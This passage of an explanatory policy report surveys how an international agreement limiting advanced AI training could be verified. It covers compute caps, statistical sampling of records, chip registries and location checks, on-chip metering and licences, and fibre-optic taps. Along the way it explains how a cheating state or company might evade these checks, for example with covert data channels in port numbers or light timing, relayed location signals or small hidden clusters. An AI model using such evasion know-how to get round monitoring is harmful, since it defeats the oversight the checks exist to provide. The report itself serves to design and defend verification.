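MIRI's proposal goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. They think that such an AI could wipe out humanity, and that the halt might have to last for decades. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

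- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines the agreement's checks.

People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

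The limit on chips complements the limits on training, because a secret cluster just under the chip limit would be very slow. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10^16, so they need about 6 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Training on such a cluster would get faster if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, the same cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP model in about 80 days. After a little more than four years, that training would take only 10^22 FLOP and would no longer be monitored. The Institute for Progress mentions a rate of at least tenfold a year, on a broader measure that includes better data and other improvements. At that rate, the training would no longer be monitored after two years. This is why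 Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

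Their draft also leaves an important gap for automated AI research because it concentrates on training. They acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, the rules must also cover inference, which requires more invasive checks. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. The ban on research would apply to AI agents' work, but a training cap would not slow them at all.

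The two proposals differ partly over whether anyone can set a threshold in time. The Institute for Progress wants careful analysis to identify the dangerous activities. Scher and colleagues think that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit has to be low and come early. MIRI's draft would also fail the institute's test of requiring little sacrifice if the risks are small, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the sacrifice.

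MIRI's training cap is easier to check because inspectors mainly have to find chips and account for their use. Under the institute's strategy, inspectors would have to distinguish risky AI research from safety research and ordinary customer work, all of which may use the same model on the same chips. The institute itself warns that without better verification technology, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing. A government that wants a narrow rule therefore has more reason to invest in verification tools than one that would accept a halt.

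A reader of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement* objected that the institute also wants to extend America's lead over China, which presumably means pressing on with the work that pacing is supposed to slow. The objection is only partly right, because several of the institute's measures, such as export controls on chips, would hold China back without speeding up American research. But those measures could make China less willing to agree to anything.

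### Which agreements states could verify

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether states could verify several kinds of agreement immediately, or after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | At once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
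| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies in computer systems and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The change from "no" to "yes" in that row matters most, because all the claims in this section concern what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues think this change could happen within a few years. States would need to install special-purpose verification equipment in data centres. They would also need a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, where tests could run on secret data without either side seeing it.

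Weapons are much harder to check. Inspectors can put a perimeter around a building and watch what goes in and out, but a drone moves about, and no army wants a rival to examine the computer inside it.

Four assumptions by Harack and colleagues make their conclusion harder to support. They assumed that developers could split the training of a large model among many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. They also assumed that algorithms might improve very quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work. If the proposed system would work under these conditions, it should also work under easier ones.

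The "yes" has two caveats. First, it depends on serious effort, and the Institute for Progress says that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification in August 2026. Second, it applies only to computations that inspectors can examine from beginning to end. Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme is not enough by itself when a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can then enter and leave. They think this problem may have no solution, and agents that do AI research may well use such tools.

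### Six layers of checking

No known tool is good enough to support an agreement alone. Baker and colleagues therefore group the possible methods into six layers:

- Security features inside AI chips report or log what the chips run.
- Network taps intercept the data that chips exchange.
- Sensors measure things like power use, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
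- Inspectors interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies gather information by their own means.

Each layer, fully built, would cover all four things A has to establish about B, the last being that B has no hidden data centre. Leaving one out would be a serious mistake, because B could cheat there. Suppose A had a 90% chance of catching B in any of the first three, but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. B would build the secret data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 20% chance of catching it. B could also cheat a little in several places at once, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part lower than the limit for the whole, perhaps half as high.

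Combining layers compensates for the weakness of each one. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of revealing the secret data centre, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

It matters that the checks are independent. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on people who know about the violation and may reveal it, so a small, loyal team could defeat both. A chip feature and a network tap from different suppliers are less likely to fail for the same reason. Harack and colleagues trust the human methods less than Baker and colleagues do. They consider these methods quick to set up and useful alongside the hardware, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone.

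### How much assurance is enough

Harack and colleagues treat the necessary level of certainty as a political choice. A little more certainty may cost money, weaken security, delay the agreement or slow down the computers, and states will differ over which of these drawbacks they are willing to accept, and how much.

They do not need perfect tools against a party that has to cheat in secret. An open attacker can fail a thousand times and try again. A secret cheat has to succeed every time. Cankaya borrows a condition for deterrence from cryptography:

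chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

In the earlier payoff table, the gain from racing in secret is 4 − 3 = 1, and detection lowers the payoff by 4 − 1 = 3. The chance of detection therefore has to exceed one in three to deter it, as before.

A penalty also lowers the chance of detection needed to meet the condition. If other countries impose sanctions worth 2 points on a country that cheats, what it loses by being caught rises from 3 points to 5, and any chance of detection above 20% is enough. When racing alone was worth 10 points, the chance had to exceed 78%. A penalty of 12 points would lower that threshold back to one in three, since 7 ÷ (9 + 12) = ⅓.

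Heavy penalties can make up for weak detection, but only if somebody can impose them in time. Sanctions will not deter a company that expects to gain an unbeatable lead from its secret project before they take effect.

### Sampling the records

A large data centre does far too much work for inspectors to check all of it. They can check a random sample, much as tax inspectors audit only some taxpayers. Let *s* be the share of records they check, and *k* the number of illicit workloads among those records. Each illicit workload escapes with probability 1 − *s*. All of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

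1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If inspectors check 1% of the records and B has run 300 illicit workloads, the chance that they check at least one illicit workload is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 30 illicit workloads, it is only 26%.

With a 1% sample, the chance of detection passes one in three at 41 illicit workloads and reaches 78% at 150. If a cheat's payoffs are such that it takes a one-in-three chance of detection to deter them, running fewer than 41 would still be worth the risk.

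Whether 41 is a lot depends on what counts as a workload. Cankaya wants to identify every forward pass, which is a single run of data through the model. A training run contains an enormous number of forward passes, so it would be very hard to hide among the records, but a few forbidden requests to an approved model could easily go undetected.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every illicit workload they check. If they recognise only half, the effective sample is 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of B's 300 workloads falls to 78%.

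Inspectors can also mistake honest work for cheating. Cankaya notes that a record B did not falsify might still fail a check because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Suppose inspectors check a million workloads a day, and one honest workload in 100,000 fails. That makes about 300 false alarms a month. If B spreads its 300 illicit workloads over the same month, a 1% sample adds about three real alarms.

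The agreement will soon collapse if A treats every alarm as a violation, but B has much less to fear if it can blame every alarm on a malfunction. A could reduce the problem by acting only when it finds three failures. But even if false alarms were rare, this would cut its chance of acting against B's 300 workloads from 95% to 58%.

Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system beforehand, learn its usual errors, and agree on an investigation that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. A could ask B for an explanation, investigate the case, and then demand more intrusive checks on a small part of B's operation. If these steps didn't settle the matter, A could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty.

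The sample also has to be random, and B has to commit to its records before it learns which ones A will check. Otherwise, B could clean up only those records. Every workload also has to be in the records. If B runs its 300 illicit workloads on chips that A doesn't know about, A can't catch them by sampling, even if it checks every record. A therefore needs to know where B's chips are.

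## Tracking AI chips and building checks into them

Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It knows much less about where the chips are. The large data centres it has identified from permits, company documents and satellite images house only about 15% of the total.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use these figures to work out where an international agreement would break down first. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) They start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break the agreement, those chips have to be under control. This leaves three tasks:

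- Send every new chip to a monitored site.
- Find the existing chips that nobody has declared.
- Make sure that nobody uses the monitored chips to break the rules.

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the measures in eight earlier proposals, including MIRI's draft agreement, by these tasks. The largest group, 15 of the 34 kinds of measure they list, deals with chips already at monitored sites. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to look for illegal chip trading, and two have none for finding hidden sites.

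*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how close the tools are to working. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research, or speculative, and used the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the main tools.

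| Tool | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Near-term |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Deployable now |
| Location by signal delay | That a chip is within some distance of a server | Near-term in software; research if it has to resist serious tampering |
| Attestation and protected execution | What software a chip ran | Near-term with existing commercial features; research for use against a hostile state |
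| Metering | How many operations a chip has done | Research |
| Expiring licence | That the issuer recently approved the chip's use | Research |
| Remote disablement | Nothing by itself, since it only stops the chip | Research; speculative politically |
| FlexHEG | How much compute and which data a developer used, and some things it did not do | Research |

### Registries and inspections

A registry gives each chip an identity number and records its movements from the factory to the scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Somebody could copy a number onto another chip, so engineers are studying physical unclonable functions, which derive an identifier from tiny accidental differences between chips. Ansari notes that the security of these functions still needs work.

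New chips are the easiest to register because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track every new AI chip from these factories to a monitored data centre. In the worst case, they could halt production.

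A chip registry depends on people entering accurate information. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. If so, the deception worked at the factory, where tracking should be easiest. Resale is harder to track. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which found restricted chips moving to China through shell companies and research programmes. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, which American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's head says the company has counted every one of its chips there.

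Inspectors can compare the registry with the chips in the racks without checking every chip. Suppose the registry lists 10,000 chips at a site and the owner has secretly sold 500 of them. If inspectors pick 60 entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

On-site inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of staff, and a visit shows only what was there that day. An owner who knows the date in advance can borrow back the missing chips. Inspectors therefore have to come at short notice and choose the sample after they arrive.

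### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, a server at a known place can check a chip's location over the internet. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no further away than

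200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, a chip within 1,000 km of it can't be in mainland China, which is about twice that far away. The chip could be much closer than 1,000 km, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away or has been smuggled. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

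A smuggler who relays the messages through another computer only slows the answer. But radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip on a purpose-built radio link could be 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could have any computer near the server answer in the chip's place, without a link to the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the method would need only a few dozen servers and that the whole network would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can, for example, rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. A separate US rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict such rentals.

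### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some kind of tracking for exported chips. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the original May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have required a location check in exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and user.

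The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". It could choose between several kinds, including signal-based location checks and periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The criticism is fair for the reason given above, although the department could still choose surprise visits.

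According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, and the Act was not yet law.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

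Nvidia has since answered part of the question. On 30 November, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

A program that customers install on their servers sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use and errors. On newer chips, it also provides an attestation, which is evidence of whether the firmware, the chip's built-in software, has been altered. An Nvidia service checks this evidence daily or on demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has also used network delays to estimate where chips are.

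Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed a penalty for refusing to comply. Smugglers have no reason to install the program. The system helps against smuggling only if someone compares the chips that send data with the chips Nvidia sold, then looks for the rest.

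All of this is designed to keep American chips out of China, so China has no reason to rely on it. The signal-delay method could still be useful in a joint agreement. Each side could measure the delays from its own servers, so it would need to trust the other side only about the chip's key.

### Checks inside the chip

Location checks don't show what a chip is computing. The most developed tool for checking that is attestation inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. A developer could run a safety test there and prove the result to a regulator without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 chip can already sign statements about its software, using secret keys installed at the factory. Nvidia added these features because cloud customers wanted protection from the companies that rent them computers.

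A chip's security features must meet a higher standard to resist a government that owns the chip and has a laboratory than to resist a cloud company trying to see its customers' data. Intel's protected environment, SGX, has suffered repeated attacks, some of which exploited changes in voltage. The features also have to work across a whole cluster, and Ansari, relying on a 2025 paper, says that Nvidia's did not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs. Nvidia's features were therefore better suited to checking a small test than to checking the training of a frontier model.

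Metering is a simpler idea. A circuit counts the operations that the chip performs, and inspectors add up the counts to see whether a developer stayed under a compute cap. There are three main designs:

- Software reads the counters that H100s already have for finding faults. This is the cheapest option, but the owner can reach the counters through the firmware.
- A separate security processor sits between the chip and the outside world and keeps count there.
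- Thousands of tiny security circuits, spread across the chip, each keep their own count. Petrie, who designed this version, would put about 10,000 of them on a chip, with up to 40,000 transistors each. That makes 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once each circuit also has to resist attacks that measure its power use. Nobody has built a working prototype of a meter secure enough to enforce a rule. Even a perfect meter would give only the total number of operations, not their purpose.

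A meter can also enforce a licence. In Petrie's design, each circuit has an allowance that goes down as the chip works, and the circuit stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. If an H100 does 10^15 operations a second, an allowance of 2.6 × 10^21 operations lasts about 30 days. To continue, the owner needs a new licence signed by the issuer. The circuit gives the issuer a fresh random number to sign each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.

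RAND researchers describe a milder version that slows the chip to 1% of its normal speed when the licence expires. A job that normally takes one day would then take more than three months. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so there is a commercial precedent for this kind of licensing. The hard part is preventing the owner from bypassing the circuit that checks the licence.

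An issuer can disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence. A government could do this to smuggled chips, or to all the chips of a country that broke an agreement. The main weakness is political, because few countries will want to run their hospitals or armies on hardware that a foreign government can turn off.

### The FlexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) combines several of these checks. Petrie and colleagues would put the AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors every instruction and all data going to or from the AI chip. It counts operations, records fingerprints of the training data, and signs statements about them. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys and may also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

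The parties can change which rules the design applies without making new chips. The design can also support claims that something did not happen. If B accounts for every operation a chip could have done in a month, and all of them belong to declared customer work, B has shown that it did no secret training on that chip.

Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they accept that early versions may be less secure and may support only simple rules. They think strong physical security could take several years. The enclosure is easier to defend than thousands of scattered circuits, but a single flaw in the guarantee processor would defeat the whole design. Nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it.

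### How secure the chips have to be

No chip is completely tamper-proof, so Ansari considers who is likely to attack a chip. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing methods can largely fix. A well-funded criminal group might attack a chip through its voltage or power use. A state can open one and edit its circuits with an ion beam.

Ansari thinks that even a state could not afford to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip. As with nuclear inspection, the realistic aim is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later.

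The argument about cost is weaker if the compute cap is low. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a state could exceed it without altering many thousands of chips.

Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty needs most are among the least mature. These include on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces rules. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that. If development began in January 2027, both steps would be complete between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

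These ratings are one researcher's reading of other people's papers, and Ansari did not test any hardware. A treaty probably doesn't need off-switches, and meters and proofs are more important. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't shut down a country's reactors remotely, and that nuclear inspection works without that power.

Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic, since they think governments could already stop monitored chips from breaking the rules. But their last resort is to cut the power to the building and check that it stays off, so the two papers mostly agree. Existing tools can support an order to halt, but a rule that slows some AI research while the same chips continue to serve customers depends much more on tools that are still being researched.

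### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia opposes part of this programme on principle. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, objected in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* to built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He pointed out that GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). Other people may also be able to find and use a back door built for one government.

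Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, but the concern about foreign buyers is real. China's internet regulator had just demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that any back door existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that forbids interpreting the Act to require mechanisms that hinder the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The supporters are right about this Act, provided that the clause stays in the final text.

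It does not help the designs that do disable chips. For those, Petrie and colleagues propose requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, so that no single country could turn off another's chips. They also propose building the guarantee processor from open-source designs, so that anyone can search it for back doors. Shared approval would answer much of the political objection, but it would do less to stop hackers, who might find a flaw that bypasses it. It is also a long way off, since Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype.

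Nvidia's objection therefore applies to some designs much more than others:

- It does not touch registries or inspections, which change nothing in the chip.
- It hardly touches location checks, attestation or meters that only report. They can't stop a chip, and Nvidia already sells chips with attestation.
- It applies fully to expiring licences, remote disablement and the parts of FlexHEG that can shut a chip down.

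The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* goes further than Nvidia, arguing that location checks would themselves make chips less secure. The argument has some merit because any added function can contain mistakes, but a fault in a program that can only report is usually less dangerous than a fault in one that can turn off a data centre. Nvidia cannot easily make this argument itself, because it now requires some customers to install reporting software.

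Foster plans to propose a law under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. This is much closer to what Nvidia objected to, so the dispute may soon resume and intensify.

### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

Security features built into new chips don't cover the millions of chips already in use. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, but its attestation works only on the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. An agreement would have to start with an honest declaration of existing chips, followed by a search for undeclared ones.

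Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes about 1.1 million of them to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace most of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for. These are very unlikely to all be in one place, so a million is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

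Inspectors can also search for buildings, but this works only for large ones. The table shows what a satellite might see at each size if the owner is not hiding anything. The last column again assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | 28 hours |
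| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 116 days |

The limit of 10,000 comes from a single public study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who tries to hide a larger site may succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

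A cap of 10^24 FLOP is therefore far below what satellites can enforce. A developer could break it in under two weeks in a building that looks like a supermarket. The same thousand chips would need more than 30 years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which two of the eight proposals suggest, so satellites would be much more useful for enforcing it. Better algorithms will gradually remove this advantage.

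China is building its own chip industry, and no American law can put a location check in a Huawei chip. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes a former US official who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. If he is right, China would need 170,000 of its own chips to match 10,000 American ones in 2027, and a site that large would be harder to hide. Others think China is catching up faster. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the other country to develop its own chips.

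Control over the supply chain is therefore a temporary advantage. While it lasts, the United States and its allies can demand security features in almost every advanced chip. Afterwards, China would have to register its own production and let others check the figures, which it is unlikely to do for a system it had no part in designing.

Developers might also avoid using AI chips in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method could train frontier models, which are much larger.

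For the next several years, any agreement will have to deal with a mixture of new, old and foreign chips, many of which can't reliably report what they are doing. Inspectors can avoid relying on the chips' reports by putting their own equipment on the power supply and network cables.

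## Recording what a data centre computes

Any recording device that A's inspectors put on B's cables would itself contain chips, and B has as little reason to trust A's chips as A has to trust B's. The device might copy B's models and its customers' messages and send them to A. Cankaya's working draft for MIRI describes a system meant to avoid this problem, but nobody has built the complete system. The draft is full of questions to specialists, and Cankaya says he makes firm assertions in it so that experts will correct them.

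### Why a chip that both sides trust is hard to make

Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to the obvious solution, a single chip with an open design that both sides help to make. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts. The sabotaged chip had the same circuits and layout as an unaltered one, so an inspector would probably miss the fault even with an electron microscope.

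The precedent from nuclear arms control is discouraging. Researchers wanted electronics that could measure a warhead and reveal only whether it passed. According to Cankaya, after three decades of work, the most complex electronics that both sides could trust were extremely simple chips. An AI chip is far more complicated, and even a device that only records traffic needs a fairly sophisticated processor to turn flashes of light into ones and zeros.

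Cankaya lets each side bring its own computers and has these computers check one another's results. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

### Splitters and one-way links

Data centres send most data over longer distances as laser light in glass fibres. A splitter consists of two fibres whose glass cores have been fused, so that part of the light continues along the original fibre, the rest goes into the other, and both carry the same data. A splitter has no electronics and nothing to program. If one side is suspicious, it can remove a splitter at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

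A one-way link has only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end can't send anything back. An optical isolator adds protection by blocking light travelling the wrong way, and splitters on either side of it let B watch for such light.

These parts let B accept A's recording device. For example, the device might send A fingerprints of B's traffic, while a splitter on the outgoing fibre gives B a copy of everything A receives. B has the original traffic, so it can compute the same fingerprints and check whether the device sent anything else.

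A's device could still hide a message in the exact timing of the flashes or in slight changes to the light. To prevent this, B adds a repeater, which reads the ones and zeros and sends them again with its own laser on its own schedule. But B's repeater could alter the fingerprints, so another splitter after the repeater returns a copy to A's device, which compares the copy with what it sent.

### One request, from the customer to the verdict

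Suppose a customer asks B's model for a lentil soup recipe. In Cankaya's design, this happens while B's servers answer:

1. The request arrives through a fibre, and the recipe leaves through the same fibre. A's device, a network tap, sees both in one stream with other customers' messages, file transfers and engineers' commands.
2. The tap cuts the stream into pieces and computes a fingerprint of each one. It does not know where the recipe begins or ends.
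3. The fingerprints leave through a split fibre, and both companies store them. Each company records when they arrived. The tap sends no times of its own, because it could hide data in their last digits.
4. B recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic.
5. B keeps the plain data, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, a list of what the fingerprints stand for. An entry might say that fingerprints 5,001 to 5,040 are the answer to request 812.

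A now holds a long list of numbers that reveals nothing about soup, and B can no longer change the record without A being able to find out. Months later, A may decide to check some of it:

6. A picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed checking room inside B's data centre.
7. B supplies the plain data behind those fingerprints, the manifest entries, and the technical details needed to run the work again.
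8. The room contains at least three sets of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set reassembles the data, compares it with the fingerprints and the manifest, runs the work again, and applies the agreed rules. For example, it checks whether the model is on an approved list.
9. If the computers agree, their verdict leaves through a fibre that both companies watch. If they found nothing wrong, it may contain only the fingerprints they checked.

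B's data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

B fails the check outright if it can't produce data that matches a fingerprint. If the computers rerun the work and get a different result, the two companies begin the agreed investigation. If the computers' results differ from one another, no verdict leaves the room. A could abuse this by making its own computer give a different result on purpose, since A would learn one bit of information from the missing verdict. Cankaya therefore wants the two companies to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

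Secrecy matters most in the checking room, because A's computers handle B's plain data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could be serious. But the room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than the whole data centre.

Recording now and checking later also lets the software in the checking room improve while the taps stay simple. B would have to hide its cheating from programs that nobody has written yet. This deters B only if a late discovery would still harm it.

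Cankaya has not settled where A's end of the link would be, how the two sides would install the equipment securely, or who would supply its electricity. An attacker could also build a copy of the system and practise attacking it in secret.

### Taps on the outside links

Cankaya wants a system that fits existing data centres, uses parts already on the market, and takes weeks or months to deploy. It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He based these ceilings on what he thinks governments and companies would accept. The system must also run mostly by itself, since he expects it to screen millions of workloads a day even if it checks only a small sample.

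Taps on the links to the outside world easily meet the cost target, because language models mostly send out text, which takes up little space. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, works through an example with a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs. Together they can write about 385,000 tokens a second. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) With the formatting that surrounds it, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out

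385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second

This is less than one gigabit a second, and an inexpensive network card can handle ten. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya prices taps for 100 times that traffic, in case the real amount is much higher. These taps would need about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at a total cost of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about this size, cost around $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to the cost.

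The estimate covers materials only. Guards, cameras, enclosures and the checking room would cost extra. Cankaya had no data on what passes through the outside links of an AI data centre. He considers this the most important unknown in judging whether taps on these links would be enough. AI companies could presumably supply this data from their own records.

The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators require evidence that will stand up in a dispute. Unlike the exchange, those monitoring a data centre have to assume that a hostile government built the taps.

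### A gateway that rewrites traffic

A tap that only listens can miss messages hidden in how data travels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to address this. Cankaya is the lead author, so the paper develops his own approach rather than independently confirming it.

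Networks divide data into packets, and each packet carries delivery information as well as content. The sending computer can freely choose some of that information. For example, it picks a port number when it opens a connection, and could use 5000 to mean zero and 5001 to mean one. At 1,000 connections a second, this would carry about 10 megabytes a day past a device that fingerprinted only the content.

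The gateway replaces such choices with random numbers. If either company supplied these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two companies generate them together. Each company picks a number and gives the other a commitment to it before either reveals its choice. They then compare the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If A picked 0110 and B picked 1010, the result is 1100. The result is random as long as at least one company chose at random.

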